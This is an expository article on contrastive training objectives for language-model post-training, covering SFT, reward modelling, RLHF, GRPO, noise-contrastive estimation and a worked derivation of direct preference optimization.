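# Contrastive alignment objectives in the post-training of large language models

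## Language model training after pretraining

A contrastive alignment objective trains a language model by raising the probability of a better response to a prompt relative to a worse one. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. Developers use these objectives in post-training, which is all the training that turns a pretrained text predictor into a usable assistant. Contrastive objectives take most of their components from the other post-training methods, which are older or more general.

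Pretraining produces a network that continues text. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave only the name and the dates of two terms in office.

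### The probability of a response

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights.

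The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Such products quickly become tiny, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the response. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of the whole response is their product, 0.36. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.223, −0.693 and −0.105, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36.

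Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, far below that of the short answer, even though its average token is more probable. This affects any loss that compares two responses of different lengths, unless the loss corrects for it.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given example responses, token by token. Its loss is the negative log-probability of those responses, averaged over a dataset $D$, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, write it:

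$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The loss for the Paris example is 1.02, and a training step raises the probabilities of the three tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. Otherwise, the loss is the same as in pretraining.

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss has no term for a worse response. SFT does lower the probability of alternatives, because softmax probabilities sum to one, but it does so without regard to their quality. If a demonstration answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", training lowers the scores of both "Lyon", which is wrong, and "The", which might begin an equally good answer. Each score falls in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that token. The demonstration doesn't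 indicate which alternatives are mistakes.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model, uses one notation for the gradients of several training methods. Each gradient is a sum of token log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. Methods that use a judgement of quality can vary the coefficient, and some can make it negative.

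### Comparisons and the reward model

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for using human preference judgements in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its three stages. In the first, the pretrained model GPT-3 underwent supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labelers. In the second, labelers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts.

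A ranking can be split into pairs. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering, while the other contains only the vague explanation "it's basically just physics". The annotator picks the first, which becomes the chosen response, and the second becomes the rejected response. Together with the prompt, they form a preference pair.

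A choice of this kind carries no number, and reinforcement learning needs one. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, supplies it by assuming that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$ and call $r$ the reward, the probability depends only on a difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

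The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward.

A reward model is a network that computes $r$ from a prompt and a response. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training picks the weights $\phi$ under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimizing

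$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. The difference inside the sigmoid is the margin. At a margin of 1 the loss is 0.31, at zero it is 0.69, and at −1, where the model has the pair the wrong way round, it is 1.31. The slope of the loss equals, in size, the probability that the model gives to the wrong ordering. Pairs that it orders wrongly therefore move the weights most, and pairs it already orders with confidence hardly move them at all.

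Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model in slides as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People also disagree with one another, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. The reward models thus predicted a labeler's choices roughly as well as a second labeler would have, but this still leaves a good deal of noise in anything trained on their scores.

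Pairs of responses taken from one ranking are not independent. Nine responses yield 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting.

### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to produce responses that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

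$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference's. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. If training has doubled the probability of the Paris answer from 0.36 to 0.72, the difference in log probability for that response is $\log 2$, or 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers its reward by 0.069. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

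The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The reward model is trained on responses that labelers compared, and for InstructGPT most of those came from SFT models. Its scores for text unlike those responses are extrapolations, so a policy trained hard enough against them can produce poor responses that score well, a problem usually called over-optimization. DPO starts from the same objective, including the penalty, but needs no separate reward model.

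Sampling a token is not differentiable, so RLHF relies on policy-gradient algorithms. These sample responses, score them, and raise the log-probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lower that of the rest. The weight on each token, positive or negative, is called its advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT used, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes several training steps on each batch of samples. To keep those steps from changing the policy too much, it clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the version with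 no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

PPO also needs a value model, a second network that estimates the reward to expect from each point in a response. For language models this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeek's own run, and computes each advantage from the group:

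$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but subtracts the KL penalty from the objective, whereas PPO implementations for language models usually subtract it from the reward.

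InstructGPT's third stage ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the full recipe to SFT alone about 73% of the time, which is evidence that comparisons add something demonstrations lack, although the full recipe also had more prompts and more training. Labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. However, scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix pretraining updates back in to recover most of the drop.

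### Rewards from a checker

For tasks where a program can check whether a response is correct, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with that check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the reward is 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group mean and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore describes training only on groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect response. Its recipe also drops the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Many RLVR projects now omit this penalty, according to Lambert's textbook.

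The name RLVR comes from the Tülu 3 project of late 2024, and the method has since used a great deal of computing power. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Recipes have gained stages over the same period, but most still begin with SFT.

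### Where the responses come from

Every method so far trains on responses, and it matters who wrote them and when. On-policy data are responses generated by the model in training; all other responses are off-policy. Offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while online training uses responses generated as training proceeds. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) separates these two distinctions, which people often conflate. Human demonstrations are off-policy and offline. Responses that a different model writes during training are online but still off-policy. A batch sampled once from the SFT model and then stored is on-policy at the first update but becomes increasingly off-policy as the policy changes. Rescoring the stored responses updates their labels but does not make them on-policy again.

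*DeepSeekMath* reports a small test of how much the source of the training responses matters in rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own responses after filtering out those with wrong answers. One version sampled responses from the initial SFT model, and the other, online version sampled them from the current policy. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, the versions performed about equally early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later. This would be expected if the initial model's responses resembled the current policy's early in training but not later.

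Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drawback of off-policy data to a mismatch between training and generation. A model trained on text it didn't write must continue its own text when it is used, and an early error can lead it into contexts that no training example covered. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same problem in students that learn only from a teacher's responses.

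In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the response and a teacher model, often a larger one, supplies its own probabilities for each token. In one common form, the weight on a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. A token to which the student gave 0.5 and the teacher 0.05 gets a weight of −2.3, and training lowers its probability. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version that compares the full distributions, using students of 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. Averaged over student sizes, it improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic reasoning. The method has since been applied to much larger models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) attributes its appeal to the density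 of the signal, since the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt. It also cites a report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in which distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

Song and Zheng point out that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance once the student's text has gone wrong. A further weakness of the single-token form is that a negative weight lowers a token's probability without identifying a replacement. The other tokens' scores rise in proportion to the probability the student already gave them, so a token that is likely under the teacher but nearly impossible under the student gains almost nothing.

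## What makes a training objective contrastive

A contrastive loss trains a model toward one response and away from another. The basic method began in statistics as a way to fit probability distributions.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed a way to fit models that give every possible data point a positive score but not a probability. Turning such scores into probabilities means dividing by their total over all possible points, and for complicated data that total is usually too expensive to compute. Their method avoids the sum by turning the problem into classification. It draws artificial "noise" points from a known distribution, mixes them with the real data and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier works from the log-ratio of the model's density $p_m$ to the noise density $p_n$. With equal amounts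 of data and noise, it is

$$G(u;\theta) = \log p_m(u;\theta) - \log p_n(u), \qquad P(u \text{ is real}) = \sigma\big(G(u;\theta)\big)$$

Where the model's density is three times the noise density, the classifier gives a point a 75% chance of being real. It can classify as well as possible only if the model's density is right. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) proved in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* that with unlimited data the best classifier recovers the true density, already normalized to integrate to one. The noise must cover every region where real data occur, because the method can't estimate the density in a region it never draws noise from.

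They also recommend noise that resembles the data, because a classifier can reject very different noise without learning much about the data's structure. Using more noise samples lowers the variance of the estimate. For an already normalized model and noise with the same distribution as the data, the variance is twice that of maximum likelihood when the two samples are equal in size, and 1.1 times when there is ten times as much noise as data.

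Like $G$, DPO's implicit reward is the log-ratio of a distribution being trained to a fixed one, except that DPO multiplies it by a constant.

### InfoNCE and the loss on a score difference

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, changed the task from judging single points to picking the real one out of several. Given some context, such as the last moments of a speech recording, a network scores one positive, which really does come next, and a number of negatives drawn at random. If the positive has score $s_+$ and the negatives have scores $s_1,\dots,s_{N-1}$, the InfoNCE loss is

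$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} e^{s_j}}$$

averaged over contexts. The fraction is the softmax probability that the network gives to the correct candidate.

The classification task served only to train the network's internal representations. On English speech, a linear classifier applied to these representations identified the current speech sound with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for one trained on labels throughout. Accuracy also depended on the choice of negatives. It was 57.3% when they came from other recordings by a mix of speakers and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. Negatives in a different voice are presumably easier to spot, which fits Gutmann and Hyvärinen's advice about noise.

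With only one negative, with score $s_-$, the loss depends on nothing but the difference between the two scores:

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + e^{s_-}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)}} = -\log \sigma(s_+ - s_-)$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give the positive a probability of $7.39/(7.39+2.72) = 0.73$ and a loss of 0.31. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same loss. The gradient pushes the positive score up and the negative score down, with a magnitude of 0.27 for each. A second negative with a score of 1 would raise the loss to 0.55. If its score were −1 instead, the gradient on it would be about a seventh of the gradient on the first negative, so training mainly pushes down the highest-scoring negatives.

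This is the same loss that trains a reward model. Substituting different scores into the formula produces different methods. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that the DPO loss resembles InfoNCE with one negative. They trained a model that answers questions about images, using its answer for the original image as the chosen response and its answer for a distorted copy as the rejected one. Ordinary contrastive learning on images would treat the distorted copy as a positive, because it shows the same thing.

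In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) derive DPO as a limiting case of a contrastive loss called InfoNCA. InfoNCA takes any number of responses to a prompt, each with a numerical reward, and converts the rewards into target probabilities with a softmax. At a temperature of 1, two responses with rewards of 2 and 1 get targets of 73% and 27%. As the temperature approaches zero, these targets approach 100% and 0%, and the loss becomes DPO's.

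Chen and colleagues also derive a loss called NCA from the original noise-contrastive estimation. It classifies each response separately as coming from either the ideal policy or the reference policy. DPO and InfoNCA constrain only the gaps between responses, so a chosen response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. NCA sets a target for each response's own probability, and in their experiments it kept the chosen response's probability from falling.

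### Three conditions

"Contrastive alignment" has no settled definition, but a workable one follows from what DPO and its relatives have in common. An objective is contrastive if it meets three conditions:

1. The loss compares at least two responses to the same prompt.
2. The score it compares is the policy's own probability of each response, or a function of that probability.
3. The gradient raises the score of one response and lowers that of another.

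A contrastive objective can compare responses through a difference of scores inside the loss, as in DPO, or through weights computed across the responses, as in NCA on pairs. Each score is a function of the response's probability, such as the log-probability, the average log-probability per token, or the log-ratio to a reference policy. An objective can be contrastive whether a person, a model or a program judged the responses, and whether training is offline or online.

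The gradient condition concerns which direction the objective pushes each score, not where the scores end up. One network produces both probabilities, so a step that lowers one can also lower the other. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, warns that the chosen response's probability can fall during DPO even as the margin widens.

| Method | Compares responses to one prompt | Scores by the policy's probability | Raises one response and lowers another |
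|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SFT | No | Yes | No |
| Rejection sampling | Only when selecting data | Yes | No |
| Unlikelihood training | No, it compares tokens | Yes | Only for tokens |
| Reward-model training | Yes | No | Yes, in the reward model |
| Losses on single labeled responses | No | Yes | Only across the dataset |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rewards differ |
| Contrastive decoding | There is no loss | The models are frozen | There is no gradient |

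### Hard cases

SFT lowers the probability of other responses only because probabilities must sum to one, so it does not specifically discourage bad ones. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee et al., 2023) illustrates this limitation with a simulated walking robot. Its contrastive method moves the robot's policy toward the preferred of two recorded movements and away from the other. In the paper's example, a policy trained to imitate the recordings also copied the unwanted movement, while the contrastive policy avoided it. The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, since a developer could remove the bad recording, although the policy would then learn nothing from it.

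Rejection sampling runs SFT only on the responses that pass a filter. The filter may compare responses to choose which to keep, but the loss never includes the discarded ones.

Unlikelihood training does include an explicit penalty. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. At each position, their loss raises the correct token $x_t$ and lowers a set $C_t$ of unwanted ones:

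$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The unwanted tokens are those already in the text, except the correct next token. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token with probability 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds only 0.11. So the loss is contrastive between tokens, but not between responses. A second version penalizes repeated phrases in text the model has generated, alternating with ordinary training. This version still doesn't compare the generated text with a better continuation. A loss that raised the probability of one whole response and penalized another response to the same prompt would meet all three conditions.

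Training a reward model is contrastive in form because the loss raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The reward model produces those scores, and the policy's weights don't change. DPO instead computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities.

Some losses, including Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and binary classifier optimization (BCO), need only single responses labeled good or bad. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) describes such data as a set of preferred responses and a separate set of non-preferred ones. The prompts in both sets come from the same distribution, but the two sets need not share any prompts. A loss on such data can raise the probability of good responses and lower that of bad ones without comparing two responses to the same prompt.

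The most debatable consequence of this definition is that it excludes losses on single responses, such as KTO. Noise-contrastive estimation also classifies single points from two unpaired sets, so KTO could reasonably be called contrastive. The definition excludes these losses because subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels everything that depends only on the prompt, such as the question's difficulty. A loss on single responses has to get a baseline in some other way.

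PPO and GRPO also differ in their baselines. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, so it can train on one response per prompt and doesn't meet the comparison condition. GRPO gets its baseline from the group, so every advantage reflects a comparison with other responses to the same prompt. When the rewards differ, GRPO meets all three conditions, so a reinforcement learning objective can also be contrastive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) rewrites GRPO as a weighted contrastive loss for rewards of 0 and 1.

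Contrastive decoding changes how a program selects text and trains nothing. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, take a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" one, such as versions of Meta's OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. The program searches for the text $y$ that maximizes

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(y \mid x)$$

Small models make the same mistakes as large ones, such as repetition, but more often, so subtracting the small "amateur" model's score from the large "expert" model's score suppresses those mistakes. In one example, the expert gave high probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which were already in the text. Subtracting the amateur's score favored "1961", a correct continuation to which the expert gave a probability of only 0.1.

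The ratio alone is a poor guide because it can be large when both probabilities are tiny. In the same example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had the highest ratio, although the expert gave it a probability of about three in a billion. Li and colleagues therefore allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's most probable token. With this limit, human evaluators preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws from the most probable tokens. The score resembles DPO's implicit reward, with the amateur in place of the reference policy, but it is used to rank possible continuations, not to update a model.

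### Alignment of representations

"Contrastive alignment" has another meaning in representation learning, where encoder networks convert items such as images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of matching items together and those of unrelated items, called negatives, apart. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains that the negatives prevent collapse, in which an encoder satisfies the training objective by giving every item the same embedding.

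The loss is often InfoNCE. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives a form of it in which two versions of the same item are the positive pair, independently drawn items are the negatives, and the score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings divided by a temperature. The same method can match photographs with captions, sentences with their translations, or users with products they might buy.

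"Alignment" here means that matching items have similar representations, and it has nothing to do with human preferences. Zhu and colleagues use the word in both senses in a single paper, with "modality alignment" for training that connects images with text and "preference alignment" for the DPO stage that follows. Negatives also play a different role from the rejected responses in preference training. A photograph of a dog is a useful negative for a photograph of a cat because it shows something else, not because it is a worse photograph. A rejected response is an attempt at the same prompt as the chosen one, and often a fairly good one.

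### Competing names

Lambert calls DPO and similar methods "direct alignment algorithms", though he concedes that the name "didn't stick much". He defines them as methods that work like DPO on static preference data. They are "direct" because the policy learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The definition excludes online training, although the same loss works on pairs that the policy generates as it learns.

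"Preference optimization" appears in the names of many methods, including DPO, but writers disagree about what the term covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses it to mean turning comparisons between responses into an objective. Mroueh contrasts it with reinforcement learning because preference optimization needs labeled data, while reinforcement learning generates its own. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies the term to 33 methods, including PPO, GRPO and even RankNet, a 2005 ranking method.

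According to Gaikwad, 25 of the 33 objectives reduce to a loss on a single score difference, and ten of those, including DPO, are algebraically the same. This test is stricter than the three conditions, and GRPO fails it because the weight on any two responses depends on which others are in the group. The test is also looser in one respect, since RankNet passes even though its scores need not come from a language model's policy.

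"Contrastive post-training" describes the form of the loss, not the source of the labels. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2024) use the term for DPO and SLiC, another loss on pairs of responses, and compare both with SFT. They found that DPO still improved their model after further SFT had stopped helping. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "contrastive objectives for policy alignment", for DPO and its offline relatives, then applies the principle to online training with a checker. This usage is the closest to the three conditions.

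"Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in AI research. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the term covers more than objectives of this kind, and that a reward is only a modeling device, not the same thing as human values. A contrastive loss can also train a model to prefer correct arithmetic, shorter answers or a particular file format.

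## Direct preference optimization, derived and tested

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model and reinforcement learning of RLHF with a single loss on preference pairs. The derivation relies on an exact formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. Inverting this formula gives the reward for which a given policy is best, so a language model's own probabilities can be used in place of a reward model.

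### The derivation in four steps

The derivation begins by solving the RLHF objective for its best policy. For a single prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{w(x,y)}\right], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

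The denominator is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, so responses with high rewards gain weight. These weights don't sum to one, but dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution. The expression then equals the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is the reweighted distribution itself:

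$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose only two responses are possible. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The weights are $0.6e^{1} \approx 1.63$ and $0.4e^{2} \approx 2.96$, which sum to 4.59, so the best policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second response would get a probability of more than 99.99%.

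Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already $10^{100}$ possible 20-token responses.

The next step solves the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)$. It is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference does, and negative for those it makes less likely. In the example, the implicit rewards are −0.52 and 0.48. Both are below the true rewards by $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.52, so the difference between the two implicit rewards is still 1.

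The Bradley-Terry model needs only that gap. Since $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big)$$

This gives the probability of a human choice without the sum that nobody can compute.

The last step puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum and looks for the weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. This is how developers train a reward model, and the loss has the same form:

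$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of the policy being trained. Computing it for both responses in a pair requires four log-probabilities and no sampling. The two from the reference policy never change, so a developer can compute them in advance. According to Lambert, this cuts peak memory by about half.

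Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by writing the reward in terms of a policy. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and every set of rewards equivalent in this way includes one that has the form of an implicit reward. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but real networks can't represent every distribution.

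### The gradient and a worked example

If $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ stand for the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_c - \nabla_\theta \ell_r\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. As in reward-model training, the sigmoid in front weights each pair by the probability given to the wrong ordering, so pairs that the implicit rewards order wrongly get more weight. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make the language model degenerate.

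The following example uses $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probabilities of two whole responses:

| Response | Reference | After training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −41 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Rejected | −38 | −45 | −7 | −0.7 |

The margin is $-0.1 - (-0.7) = 0.6$. The implicit rewards now give the correct ordering a probability of $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 65%. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.44, and the gradient weight from 0.5 to about 0.35.

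Judged by the loss, training has gone well, but the chosen response has fallen to 37% of its original probability and the rejected response to about a thousandth of its own. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it would be the same if the chosen response had gained 1 and the rejected one had lost 5. Researchers call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

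A positive margin also doesn't guarantee that the policy favors the chosen response. The reference in this example made the rejected response about 7.4 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 2 in log-probability. If training had closed only half that gap, the margin would be 0.1 and the chosen response would have the higher implicit reward, but the policy would still be about 2.7 times as likely to generate the rejected response as the chosen one.

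### The role of β

In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the DPO loss, it sets how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin. Suppose people prefer one response to another 75% of the time. The loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of $\log 3$, or 1.10, where the sigmoid equals 0.75. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio of the two probabilities must be 9 times its value under the reference to reach this margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, it must be about 59,000 times that value. A small $\beta$ therefore permits large departures from the reference, and Lambert warns that it can lead to over-optimization.

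In DPO, the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ fix the solution in advance, and training never measures how far the policy has moved on text it generates. In online reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, the KL penalty applies to fresh samples throughout training, and some developers adjust its strength as they go.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided both the preference labels and the true reward, so the researchers could measure the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, outperforming even PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.

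On Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged the DPO model's summary better than a human-written one about 61% of the time. The preference pairs came from a different SFT model than the one being trained, so DPO worked despite some mismatch between its data and its reference policy. On news articles, which were absent from the preference data, the same model's summaries beat the reference summaries only 36% of the time.

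The dialogue test used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. No SFT model was available for this dataset, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses. After DPO, the model's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than not. The model's answers were also about as good as those from a method that takes much more compute, which samples 128 answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

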